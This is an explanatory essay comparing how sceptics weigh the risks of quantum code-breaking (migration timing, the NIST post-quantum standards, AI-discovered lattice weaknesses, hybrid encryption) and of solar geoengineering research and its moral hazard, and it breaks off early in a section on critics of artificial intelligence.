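Suppose a clinic must keep each record secret for 10 years and needs 7 years to replace its encryption. The last records it sends under the old encryption, in year 7, must stay secret until year 17. If a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in year 15, an attacker who saved the records sent from year 5 to year 7 can read them while they are still supposed to be secret. The clinic could wait three years before starting the replacement if the computer arrived in year 20 instead.

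Seven years may be optimistic. NIST notes that earlier changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026). If *y* is 15, the clinic would already be late for any machine that arrives within 25 years.

Suppose that exposure of the records would cost £100 million, that starting now would prevent half of that loss, and that starting now costs £2 million more than waiting. For someone who gives *z* < 17 only a 10 per cent chance, starting now is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × £100 million, or £5 million, under the expected-harm formula, so that person should start. For someone who gives it a 2 per cent chance, starting now is worth only £1 million, so that person should wait.

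Doubt about timing is usually a reason to wait, but it is a weaker reason here because upgrading later can't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded. Even someone who expects it to take 40 years to build a quantum computer that can break today's encryption should already have replaced that encryption for secrets that must last 50 years.

Digital signatures prove that a payment or software update came from its supposed sender. Nobody can forge one until the machine exists, so for signatures *x* is effectively zero and only the replacement time matters. But that time can be long. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* points out that some devices check their own software with cryptography that nobody can replace after the device leaves the factory.

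### Kalai and Dyakonov on noise

On good machines, an operation between two qubits goes wrong roughly once in every few hundred to a thousand attempts. Breaking RSA takes billions of operations, so engineers need error correction, which spreads the information in one "logical" qubit over many physical ones.

A simple error-correcting code for ordinary bits stores each bit three times and takes a majority vote. If each copy is wrong 1 time in 100, independently of the others, the vote is wrong only about 1 time in 3,400. Qubits can't be copied, so quantum codes are more elaborate, but they also need errors to be rare and mostly independent. Above a certain error rate, adding qubits makes the result less reliable.

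Gil Kalai, a mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues that engineers will never get far enough below that rate. He thinks small quantum devices without error correction can do only calculations that are easy for an ordinary computer. Producing qubits good enough for error correction is harder than any of those calculations, he argues, so such devices can't do it. He also expects closely linked qubits to have errors at the same time. The extra qubits would then fail together, as the Shuttle's two O-rings did in the cold.

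This argument has the merit of being testable, and some experiments have counted against it. In December 2024 Google reported that the error rate of a logical qubit on its Willow chip roughly halved each time researchers enlarged the code, from a 3-by-3 grid to 5-by-5 and then 7-by-7. A team at the University of Science and Technology of China reported a smaller improvement of the same kind a year later. After the Willow announcement, Kalai urged caution about Google's claims, which he thought might reflect mistakes in method. That response is harder to maintain now that a second laboratory has seen the effect.

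But Willow's logical qubit still had an error about once in 700 cycles. If every enlargement continued to cut the error rate by the same factor, reaching one error in a trillion cycles would take 28 more enlargements and nearly 8,000 physical qubits for each logical one. Kalai could still turn out to be right before the qubits reach that size.

The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov, of the University of Montpellier, was blunter in *The Case Against Quantum Computing* (2018). Describing the state of 1,000 qubits takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10³⁰⁰, which is far more than there are particles in the observable universe. Dyakonov did not believe that anyone could control so many continuously varying quantities. The usual answer is that nobody has to control them individually. Listing the probability of every possible result of tossing 1,000 coins also takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers, but a person tossing them handles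 only 1,000 coins. Dyakonov's stronger objection was that theorists assumed a precision that experimenters had not shown.

### Gutmann and Neuhaus on factoring records

The computer scientists Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025) examined the factoring records of quantum computers in *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer*. A group at IBM factored 15 in 2001, and others later announced factoring far larger numbers, some more than 20,000 bits long. Gutmann and Neuhaus matched the records with a home computer from 1981, an abacus and a dog that barked three times to give 3 as a factor of both 15 and 21.

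The records for large numbers relied on ones that were easy to factor. One trick was to choose two primes that are almost equal. For example, 10,403 is 101 × 103, and its square root is just under 102, so a search that starts there finds the factors at once. The rules for making real RSA keys exclude such pairs. Another trick was to do most of the work on an ordinary computer first and leave the quantum device a different and easier problem. According to Schneier (2025), in *Cheating on Quantum Computing Benchmarks*, the largest number that the paper accepts as legitimately factored is 35. ZHAW, the Swiss university where Neuhaus teaches, says the tricks behind the records would not work on ordinary RSA keys.

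The paper shows that the announcements were worthless as a measure of progress, but it is weaker evidence that progress is slow. Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, calculated in 2025 that factoring 21 takes more than 100 times as many two-qubit operations as factoring 15. The largest number honestly factored will therefore hardly increase until error correction works well, after which it could rise quickly. The summary of a talk on the paper at the OpenSSL Conference (2025) still says that quantum factoring could fatally weaken public-key cryptography if engineers can build large enough machines.

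Gutmann nevertheless thinks that migration wastes effort. In his talk *Why Quantum Cryptanalysis is Bollocks*, he argued that attackers nearly always get around encryption instead of breaking it, and that replacing algorithms takes time away from fixing the faults that attackers do use. Mosca's inequality has no term for this objection. The clinic might prevent more harm by spending its £2 million on updating old software.

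Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, doesn't expect quantum computers to break real RSA keys any time soon. When Google announced in 2026 that it would finish its migration to quantum-resistant encryption by 2029, he still called the decision a good one, because he thinks organisations should always be able to replace their cryptography easily.

### How large a machine, and how soon

In 2019 Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney estimated that fewer than a million qubits could do it in less than a week. In March 2026 Google researchers estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break Bitcoin's elliptic-curve cryptography in minutes. A paper dated 23 November 2026 used AI to make the attack on RSA even more efficient, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to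 Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*.

Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* (2026) notes that the largest machines have a few thousand error-prone qubits, so they are still a few hundred times too small. But between 2019 and 2025, better algorithms and error-correcting codes reduced the number of qubits needed by a factor of twenty. Anyone who judges the danger only by the size of today's machines will miss this kind of progress. However, Gidney's figures assume that a million qubits can run for days at error rates that laboratories have achieved only on much smaller devices.

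Forecasts vary widely. In 2024 someone from NIST told AIwire that estimates for a code-breaking machine ran to 10 to 15 years, but that nobody knew for certain (*NIST QA Getting Ready for the Post Quantum Cryptography Threat*). A 2025 survey of experts for the Global Risk Institute in Toronto put the average chance of such a machine within 10 years at 28 to 49 per cent, depending on how one reads the ranges the experts chose. Mosca, who co-wrote the survey, runs a company that sells advice on quantum-safe security, and most people who agree to answer such a survey work in the field. Even if the true figure were a third of the lower estimate, the clinic in the example would have reason to start replacing its encryption. In December 2026 Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist who has often criticised the industry's hype, told AFP that some people expect such a machine "within a few years"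 (The Standard, *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*).

### The new standards and the deadlines

NIST spent about eight years choosing replacements through an open competition in which cryptographers attacked one another's designs. In August 2024 it published three standards. ML-KEM sets up shared keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA make digital signatures. These algorithms, known as post-quantum cryptography, run on ordinary computers but are designed to resist attacks by quantum ones.

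ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is easy in two dimensions but seems extremely hard in hundreds, even for a quantum computer. FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks* explains that SLH-DSA uses different mathematics and that NIST included it as a backup.

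The main official deadlines are:

| | Deadline |
|---|---|
| New purchases for US national security systems | From January 2027 |
| Most sensitive US federal systems | End of 2030 for setting up keys, end of 2031 for signatures |
| All systems under NIST's standards | RSA and elliptic curves discouraged after 2030, forbidden after 2035 |
| British organisations | Plan by 2028, urgent upgrades by 2031, everything by 2035 |

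The dates for Britain come from its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Cyber chiefs unveil new roadmap for post-quantum cryptography migration*. On 3 December 2026 NIST said it would bring its own dates forward, but it has not yet given new ones.

Progress is uneven. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, says that 73 per cent of the human traffic reaching its network already uses post-quantum encryption. Most of these users only had to update their browsers. Organisations with their own equipment have a harder job. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026), Congress's auditors found in October 2026 that federal agencies had not prepared adequately and that some had not even identified all their vulnerable systems. Gongora, in *Digital security*, writes that the organisations his university works with accept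 the threat but ask whether they could wait a few more years.

### SIKE and the danger of a bad replacement

Mathematicians have attacked RSA since the 1970s, and the newer methods meant to replace it have had much less scrutiny. SIKE, a candidate for setting up keys, had small keys and a design that dated back to 2011. In July 2022 NIST kept it in the competition for further study. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium broke it in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. SIKE's users had to publish some extra points on a curve, and the attack used a theorem from 1997 to recover the secret from those points.

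An organisation that had replaced RSA with SIKE to guard against a quantum computer that might never be built would have exposed its messages to anyone with a desktop computer. The risk of adopting a weak replacement is a stronger reason for caution than any doubt about quantum hardware, because it applies even if the hardware arrives on schedule.

In April 2024 the researcher Yilei Chen announced a fast quantum attack on lattices, and experts took eight days to find the mistake in it, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography* (2024). In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate signature scheme in NIST's competition. That attack was real, and HAWK then dropped out of the competition,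 according to the newsletter zkSecurity. The competition is meant to expose such weaknesses before a scheme is put into use, and no working system used HAWK.

### The lattice attack of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results from an unreleased Claude model. The most important result is a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both standards use structured lattices, which follow an extra algebraic pattern. The pattern makes keys smaller and calculations faster but also gives an attacker something to exploit.

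The algorithm runs in "quasi-polynomial" time, so its running time grows far more slowly with key length than that of earlier attacks. It can still be slower at the key sizes people use. As an invented example, suppose an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size *n* and a new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ *n*)³. The new attack is slower at *n* = 100, where it takes about 2²⁹³ steps compared with 2¹⁰⁰ for the old one, but faster at *n* = 10,000, where it takes about 2²³⁴⁶ steps compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

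The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, found that the work fell far short of breaking either standard. One member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, told ITPro that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be enough to break the weakest versions (*Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). IBM developed the algorithms behind both standards, so it has an interest in defending them, but Anthropic reached the same conclusion in its own report.

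The panel expects the attack to improve soon, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. It also found that lengthening the keys in certain ways would add much less protection against quantum attack than cryptographers had believed. This matters because longer keys are a common defense when attacks improve. The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its long-term confidence in structured lattices had fallen, while the other three papers had raised its confidence in lattices without the extra pattern.

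CIRG still recommended continuing the migration, because a quantum computer could break RSA with far fewer resources than this attack needs. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. A quantum sceptic has even less reason to worry about this attack, since it needs a machine that the sceptic thinks nobody can build. The sceptic should worry more about attacks that run on ordinary computers, like the one that broke SIKE.

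### Weaknesses in today's encryption

That same week, sceptics got a new reason to consider migrating. OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's new standards. US officials saw no immediate and widespread threat but urged everyone to migrate faster. The two companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they intended.

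They have not published the methods, so outsiders can't tell how serious the weaknesses are or whether an attacker would need a quantum computer to exploit them. If an ordinary computer is enough, the old encryption would be unsafe even if Kalai is right about noise. People who had migrated only because of quantum computers would then be protected against these attacks too. That would be partly luck, but being able to replace an algorithm quickly helps whatever the reason.

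### Hybrid encryption

Hybrid encryption combines an old method with a new one. Two computers agree on one secret with elliptic curves and another with ML-KEM, then mix the two to make the key that protects the message. If the mixing is sound, an attacker has to break both methods to read the message. NIST allows hybrid encryption, and Apple announced a hybrid for iMessage in February 2024.

Suppose a quantum sceptic and a quantum believer both give ML-KEM a 5 per cent chance of failing while a secret still matters, but the sceptic gives elliptic curves a 1 per cent chance and the believer gives them 50 per cent. If the failures are independent, their chances of losing the secret are:

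| | Old method alone | New method alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Believer | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |

The sceptic would rather keep the old method than switch to the new one, and the believer would rather switch, but both do best with the hybrid. Its weak point, like that of the satellites in the missile shield, is the assumption that failures are independent. If researchers improved the lattice attack enough, one large quantum computer could break both methods. An AI system that is good at finding mathematical weaknesses might also find one in each.

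Hybrids also suit people who distrust the authorities. The security engineer Alec Muffett has suggested that the US National Security Agency (NSA) could have exaggerated the quantum threat to push the world towards untested algorithms that it could more easily manipulate. He offers no evidence that it did. With a hybrid, a secret flaw in the new method would not expose anyone's messages as long as the old method held.

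Cryptographers and governments disagree about whether to require hybrids. CIRG encourages them, and the German and French cybersecurity agencies have long favoured them. The NSA does not require them for national security systems, and the NCSC regards them as a temporary measure. They object that two methods mean more code, more chances of a programming mistake, and a second migration later to remove the old method. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, had a proposal to specify ML-KEM on its own for secure web connections. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein fought it, and supporters replied that the specification would be optional.

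Bernstein's side currently has the better argument for setting up keys. In the usual hybrid, the elliptic-curve part adds 32 bytes to an ML-KEM key of 1,184 bytes, and most systems already contain the code for it. Hybrid signatures are harder, because everyone who checks one has to know whether to require both halves. Gutmann would still object, since installing a hybrid takes at least as much work as installing the new method alone.

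## Solar geoengineering: researching what one hopes is never used

The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines sent about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins roughly 12 kilometres up. The haze cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. Solar geoengineering would imitate such eruptions by replenishing a thin layer of reflective particles each year to offset some of the warming from greenhouse gases.

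Nobody has tried solar geoengineering on a scale that could affect the climate, but few scientists doubt that enough particles in the upper atmosphere would cool the Earth. Most critics doubt that it is worth doing, unlike quantum sceptics, who think nobody can build a large quantum computer. Some of the people who have studied solar geoengineering longest hope nobody ever uses it.

### How particles would cool the planet

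In the most studied version, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, about 20 kilometres above the tropics. The gas turns into droplets of sulphuric acid, which scatter some sunlight back into space as winds carry them around the world. Rain washes such droplets out of the lower atmosphere in about a week, but the stratosphere has no rain, so they stay up for a year or more.

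Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, is one of the idea's best-known critics. In *Stratospheric Aerosol Geoengineering* (2014), he cited estimates that aircraft could deliver a million tonnes of sulphur a year for a few billion dollars. But he warned that new sulphur tends to join existing droplets and enlarge them. Larger droplets reflect less sunlight for their weight, so the same cooling might take ten times as much sulphur.

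One of the main physical risks is reduced rainfall, especially in the summer monsoons that water much of Asia and Africa, because less sunlight at the surface means less evaporation. Another is ozone loss, because the droplets provide surfaces on which chlorine left over from old refrigerants and spray cans changes into forms that destroy ozone. The Antarctic ozone hole should stop forming around 2050 or 2060, but Robock cites calculations that geoengineering would keep it going for another two or three decades.

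The other danger is that the supply of new particles stops suddenly, perhaps because of a war or an economic collapse. About 37 per cent of the particles would remain after one year, 14 per cent after two and 5 per cent after three. The greenhouse gases would still be there, and the warming the particles had been preventing would arrive 5 to 10 times as fast as it otherwise would. If the normal rate were 0.2°C a decade, warming would speed up to between 1 and 2°C a decade.

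### Robock's twenty reasons

In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on ozone, suggested that scientists take solar geoengineering seriously because governments were doing so little about emissions. That November, at a NASA-sponsored conference, Robock began writing down objections. He published them as *20 reasons why geoengineering may be a bad idea* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2008).

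Besides the physical risks, the list included human error, military use, and control by private companies. Robock asked how the world would agree on a temperature if Russia wanted it a couple of degrees warmer and India a couple of degrees cooler. He also pointed out that particles would do nothing to stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic.

A colleague replied in the same issue that much science has unintended consequences and raises questions of commercial and military control. For these to count as objections, Robock would have to show that the risks were unusually large. He would need more than a list to show that, and research can measure at least some of the risks.

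Robock supported a moderate amount of theoretical research, to help find out whether geoengineering really was a bad idea. But he warned of a slippery slope and opposed even small experiments in the stratosphere until computer models had shown that people could avoid the known dangers. Whaley and Leinen (2008), in *Geoengineering could buy the time needed to develop a sustainable energy economy*, observed that the reasons he listed seemed to count against using the technology rather than studying it, and that he had just won a government grant to study it himself. Whaley and Leinen worked for a company that hoped to fertilise the ocean with iron, so they had an interest in keeping such research going, but their point about his reasons was correct.

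*Publications by Alan Robock on climate intervention (geoengineering)* listed 82 publications by January 2026. The latest version of Robock's list of geoengineering risks, from 2020, has 28 entries.

### How GeoMIP works

The early computer simulations were hard to compare. One group simulated cooling only the Arctic and another the whole planet, and each assumed different amounts of greenhouse gas and sulphur. When two models disagreed about rainfall, nobody could tell whether the models or the assumptions caused the difference.

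Robock, his student Ben Kravitz and others started the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project, or GeoMIP, around 2010. Its organisers write exact instructions for an experiment, and modelling groups around the world run it and share the results. A typical climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes about 100 kilometres across and calculates the wind, temperature and rain in each of them, step by step. A drought that appears in only one model may be a quirk of that model, but if a dozen independent models predict it, it more likely comes from something they all represent, such as basic physics.

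Kravitz, Robock and colleagues (2013), in *An overview of the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project (GeoMIP)*, described the first four experiments:

| | Greenhouse gases | Cooling |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples | Dimmer sun, enough to cancel the extra heating |
| G2 | Carbon dioxide rises 1 per cent a year | Gradually dimming sun |
| G3 | A moderate rise from 2020 | Enough sulphur to cancel the further heating |
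| G4 | The same rise as in G3 | 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, a quarter of a Pinatubo |

In all but G1, the cooling stops abruptly after 50 years and the simulation runs for another 20.

No government would do what G1 describes. The organisers made it extreme so that the effects would stand out from ordinary weather, and they dimmed the sun because any climate model can do that. Robock's 2008 article gave an estimate that 1.8 per cent less sunlight would offset a doubling of carbon dioxide. Each doubling adds about the same amount of heat, so G1, which offsets a quadrupling, should need about 3.6 per cent. Visioni, Kravitz and colleagues (2023), in *The scientific and community-building roles of the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project (GeoMIP)*, reported that 20 models needed between 3.8 and 5.0 per cent.

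Kravitz and others published the G1 results from 12 models in *Climate Model Response from the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project (GeoMIP)*. In the simulations, dimming the sun cancelled most of the warming and prevented 97 per cent of the loss of Arctic sea ice. But compared with the preindustrial climate, the tropics were 0.3°C cooler and the poles 0.8°C warmer, because dimming the sun removes the most heat where sunlight is strongest, while carbon dioxide traps heat everywhere.

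Across 92 per cent of the globe, the balance between rainfall and evaporation changed by less than 0.2 millimetres a day. That can add up to 73 millimetres a year, which matters in a dry country. Some tropical regions got less rain. None of the models could restore both temperature and rainfall. When the dimming brought the average temperature back to its old level, the world became too dry.

### What the research did to the objections

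The results strengthened Robock's warning about a sudden stop. In every model, temperatures returned within a few years to roughly where they would have been without geoengineering. The results also supported the ozone objection. In the G3 and G4 experiments, damaging ultraviolet light near the poles rose by 5 per cent over the year and by 12 per cent in spring, although few of the models could simulate the chemistry involved.

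The models confirmed that the world would become drier on average, but the changes in G1 look milder than Robock's 2008 claim that geoengineering would condemn hundreds of millions of people to drought. Visioni and colleagues caution that dimming the sun in a model is a poor substitute for simulating particles when predicting rain in a particular region. The choice of baseline also matters, because a farmer may get less rain than in 1850 and still be better off than in a much hotter world.

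Some objections became weaker. Robock had suspected that geoengineering would be very expensive, but by 2014 he thought cost would not stop a world determined to do it. A low cost also has a drawback, because it would tempt more governments to use the technology. Acid rain looked less serious too, since the proposed 5 to 10 million tonnes a year is small next to the roughly 100 million that people already emit by burning fuel. He still expected some harm to health and ecosystems.

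GeoMIP's climate models can't resolve the political objections, which concern who would control the temperature and whether armies or companies would misuse the technology. They also can't rule out surprises. Kravitz and colleagues warned that models can agree and still be wrong, since nobody has observations of geoengineering to check them against. *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (Roberts, 2026) reports that researchers still disagree by a factor of two about some of the basic physics of the particles. New objections also keep appearing. *Scientists warn of new risks linked to plan to dim the Sun* (Geo News, 2026) reported Robock's warning that airline passengers could breathe in hazardous amounts of the chemicals.

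### Whether studying the dangers promotes the technology

Robock may have helped the technology he opposes. Research could make the idea respectable. It could also create equipment, skills and a group of people whose careers depend on the subject. Finally, the prospect of a fix could lead governments to cut emissions less. This effect is called moral hazard, a term from insurance, where insured drivers may take less care. Of these three mechanisms, the growth of skills and careers has the best evidence.

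The idea has become more respectable. *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026) quotes the climate scientist Jessica Wan as saying that the subject was "pretty taboo for a long time". International assessments of climate change and the ozone layer now cite GeoMIP's results. In October 2026, more than 250 people attended a three-day meeting on climate intervention in Reykjavik.

It is much harder to show that research caused the change. The world has become hotter, and one of the Reykjavik organisers said in Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) that existing climate policy could no longer deliver a safe future. Research has also given opponents better arguments. In *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* (2026), Church speaks for the Center for International Environmental Law, a campaign group that wants a permanent ban. She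 fears that a May 2026 UN Environment Programme paper will make geoengineering seem normal by calling for more research. Yet the same paper concluded that the science does not support geoengineering as a viable climate solution. Church herself says hundreds of experts want to prevent it because of decades of research into its risks.

The evidence that research builds a constituency is more direct. Visioni and colleagues, including Robock, report that fewer than 10 early-career researchers attended the field's first Gordon Conference in 2017 and more than 50 attended in 2022. They say GeoMIP's social side is as valuable as its science. They also see no need for many more models to simulate a sudden stop, partly because earlier experiments had answered the main questions and partly because people may think the disastrous uses GeoMIP simulates are realistic. The first reason is good, but the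 second could lead risk researchers to avoid the worst cases, which are the ones most worth studying.

In a 2009 RealClimate article, Robock described how research might lead to use. Eruptions in 2008 and 2009 had put 1.5 million and 1 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and scientists could see the clouds but could not detect any effect on the climate. A test would therefore have to be so large that it amounted to geoengineering, he argued, and by then commercial interests would make it hard to stop. He gave the Star Wars missile defence programme as an example of one that continued even though it had never worked.

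Simple statistics support the first part of his argument. Suppose the world's average temperature varies naturally by about 0.1°C from year to year. To detect a cooling of 0.05°C at the usual confidence level, scientists would have to compare about 32 years of the test with 32 years without it, even if nothing else changed. A cooling of 0.5°C would be detectable within a year, but that is as much as Pinatubo produced.

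Supporters of research accept much of this. The *SAI Research Roadmap* from Reflective, a non-profit that wants more and better-organised research, starts with existing evidence, then proposes small outdoor experiments and larger tests of how particles spread. In its last phase, "monitored cooling", scientists would check the climate's response as the cooling began. The earlier phases, which include work on aircraft and spraying equipment, would cost between $370 million and about $1.4 billion. The work could stop at gates between phases, but by then many people would have skills, jobs and equipment useful mainly if it continued.

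So far this shows that research builds support for more research. It doesn't show that research leads to use, and Robock's own career is a counterexample.

### Experiments on moral hazard

Researchers have tested for moral hazard among ordinary people more thoroughly than for either of the other mechanisms, and have mostly not found it. In a study published in 2016, Christine Merk and two colleagues gave more than 650 people in Germany the chance to spend real money on carbon offsets, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere. People who had first learned about stratospheric particles bought more offsets than people who had not, apparently because they found the idea threatening.

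Dan Kahan and colleagues (2015) ran an experiment with about 3,000 people in the United States and England. One group read a news story about geoengineering, another read one about limits on emissions, and a third read something unrelated. All then judged a scientific study about climate change. People with opposing cultural outlooks disagreed less about the study after reading about geoengineering than after reading about emission limits.

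In an American experiment by Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues (2019), people who read a text presenting geoengineering as a major solution worried less about climate change and were less supportive of cutting emissions. The effect was weaker when the text described it as a small part of the solution. How researchers and companies describe the technology may therefore matter more than whether people hear about it.

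Philipp Schoenegger and Kian Mintz-Woo (2024) gave 2,284 Americans a text about solar geoengineering, climate change in general or another subject. Participants could then donate money they had earned to climate charities and click on links to petitions. The researchers also asked them whether they supported a carbon tax and meant to reduce their own emissions. Reading about geoengineering made no detectable difference, and the sample was large enough that a sizeable effect would probably have shown up.

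Talbot Andrews and two colleagues (2022) ran a game in which groups paid to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player acted as a policymaker and could use geoengineering. The other players kept contributing when the policymaker used it. But many policymakers avoided geoengineering because they expected the others to stop contributing, and this led to disasters that the groups could have prevented.

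None of these experiments tested governments or oil companies, the actors most critics worry about. A government could cut emissions less without anybody in it being careless. Suppose it estimates that each tonne of emissions does £100 of damage, and it pays for every cut that costs less than the damage it prevents. If geoengineering would halve the damage and the government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of using it, the expected damage is £90 a tonne, and the government drops every cut that costs between £90 and £100. At an 80 per cent chance, the expected damage is £60, and it also drops the cuts that cost between £60 and £90. If nobody ever uses the technology, the government will have cut too little because it wrongly trusted that the technology would be used. On this reasoning, research that reveals dangers should reduce moral hazard, because it makes governments less confident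 that they could rely on the technology.

### The Non-Use Agreement and the reply to it

In January 2022 Frank Biermann of Utrecht University and other academics proposed an International Non-Use Agreement on solar geoengineering. Governments that joined would promise not to fund the technology's development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents on it or use it. They would also promise to oppose support for it by international bodies. Hundreds of academics have signed in support of the proposal.

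They argue that nobody can fully know the risks in advance, that hopes for a fix will weaken efforts to cut emissions, and that no world institution could fairly decide everybody's temperature. The last argument would hold even if GeoMIP's models were perfect. Heatmap News describes the proposal as a call to end public funding for research, but its text says that it would not prohibit climate research as such. Robock's simulations might still be allowed, though governments would have to distinguish studying particles from developing the technology.

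Supporters of research usually reply that ignorance would leave the decision to the least careful people. Gruener (2026) complains in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that after six decades nobody can say whether the world could ever use the technology responsibly or should rule it out. If a government panics during a run of terrible heatwaves, she and other supporters would want it to have good evidence about the effects on the monsoon before it acts.

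This reply is convincing for modelling, which has already exposed dangers that a desperate government might have overlooked, but less so for spraying equipment, which would also make it easier for that government to go ahead. In one version of the reply, the danger is a billionaire or a small country acting alone, but the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reported a finding that such rogue players are unlikely to seize control. Large states are a more realistic concern. Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) argues that states and companies increasingly seem to pursue the technology for strategic advantage while the rules lag behind.

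### SCoPEx, ARIA and Stardust

Harvard's SCoPEx project planned to release at most a couple of kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon in the stratosphere and measure how it behaved. In 2021 the team planned to test the balloon over northern Sweden without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region, objected to the whole project, and the team called off the flight. Harvard ended SCoPEx in March 2024 without ever flying the balloon. The project stopped even though it had money, equipment and a famous university behind it, so research does not always lead to deployment in the way Robock worried it could.

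The same year, a project in Alameda, California, sprayed sea salt from an old aircraft carrier. Marcus recounts in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* that the project soon shut down after residents complained that nobody had consulted them.

The British government has gone further. Its research agency ARIA is spending about £57 million on a programme called Exploring Climate Cooling, which includes five small outdoor experiments. POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing for the British parliament, puts worldwide research funding from 2007 to 2025 at about $340 million, half of it public. In 2025 alone, companies and philanthropists provided more than $60 million. Some of the experts POST consulted said that worries about moral hazard had delayed rules for research. If so, experiments are less regulated than the people with those worries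 would like.

Private companies have a stronger motive to continue. Three physicists, two of whom had been nuclear physicists for the Israeli government, founded Stardust Solutions in 2023. The company has raised $75 million, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). It is developing its own particles, the means to spread them and a monitoring system, which it intends to sell to governments. Yanai Yedvab, one of the founders, told Marcus that it would be irresponsible not to do the work now, in case governments need it in a decade.

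IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported in March that Stardust planned outdoor tests as early as April. Douglas MacMartin of Cornell University, who studies geoengineering himself, thought the company was moving far too fast and telling outsiders too little about its materials. Stardust's investors lose money if the answer to Gruener's question is no, which is a good reason to have public researchers answer it.

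A smaller American firm, Make Sunsets, releases sulphur dioxide from balloons and sells "cooling credits". *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reported on 2 December that the firm had enough cash for 13 months.

Governments have not agreed on binding international rules for the research. Members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity accepted a moratorium on large-scale geoengineering in 2010, but it doesn't expressly forbid small commercial tests. In April 2026 the Council of the European Union called for a further moratorium on deployment. African ministers and a growing number of Pacific island states support non-use. The British government will pay for outdoor experiments but says it has no plans to use the technology.

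## Artificial intelligence: critics who study its harms

Researchers study the dangers of solar geoengineering mostly in computer models, but critics of artificial intelligence (AI) can study a technology that is already used in hospitals and offices, where it sometimes fails. These critics disagree with AI developers mainly about what comes next. The leading AI companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people. Some of their staff expect superintelligence to follow within years. This would be AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, and they think it could kill everyone.

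### Who doubts what

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think AI will change the world gradually, over decades, as electricity did. They make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing, but companies have to turn each new ability into a product, and customers have to reorganise their work around it. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures because owners first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will be much more capable than people using AI, so they don't expect a superintelligence that nobody can control.

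Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a "normal" technology is necessarily harmless or predictable. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they pointed out that the harm chatbots did to some users' mental health had surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many people had predicted had not happened.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the claims made for chatbots, has doubts mainly about timing. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) wrote that machines would presumably become superintelligent eventually. He sees many real risks in AI but rejects the idea that it will wipe out humanity by 2030. Even a hostile superintelligence would have to find a way to kill everyone, and he has never seen a convincing explanation of how it would.

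The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio doubts AI's performance. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) called the machines fragile and the evidence that AI is heading towards AGI flimsy. He thinks one of the biggest dangers of AGI is believing in it, because people who think today's systems are a few years from superhuman ability will trust them with jobs they can't do. In the formula for misplaced trust, this belief raises *f*, the chance that people rely on the technology and are harmed.

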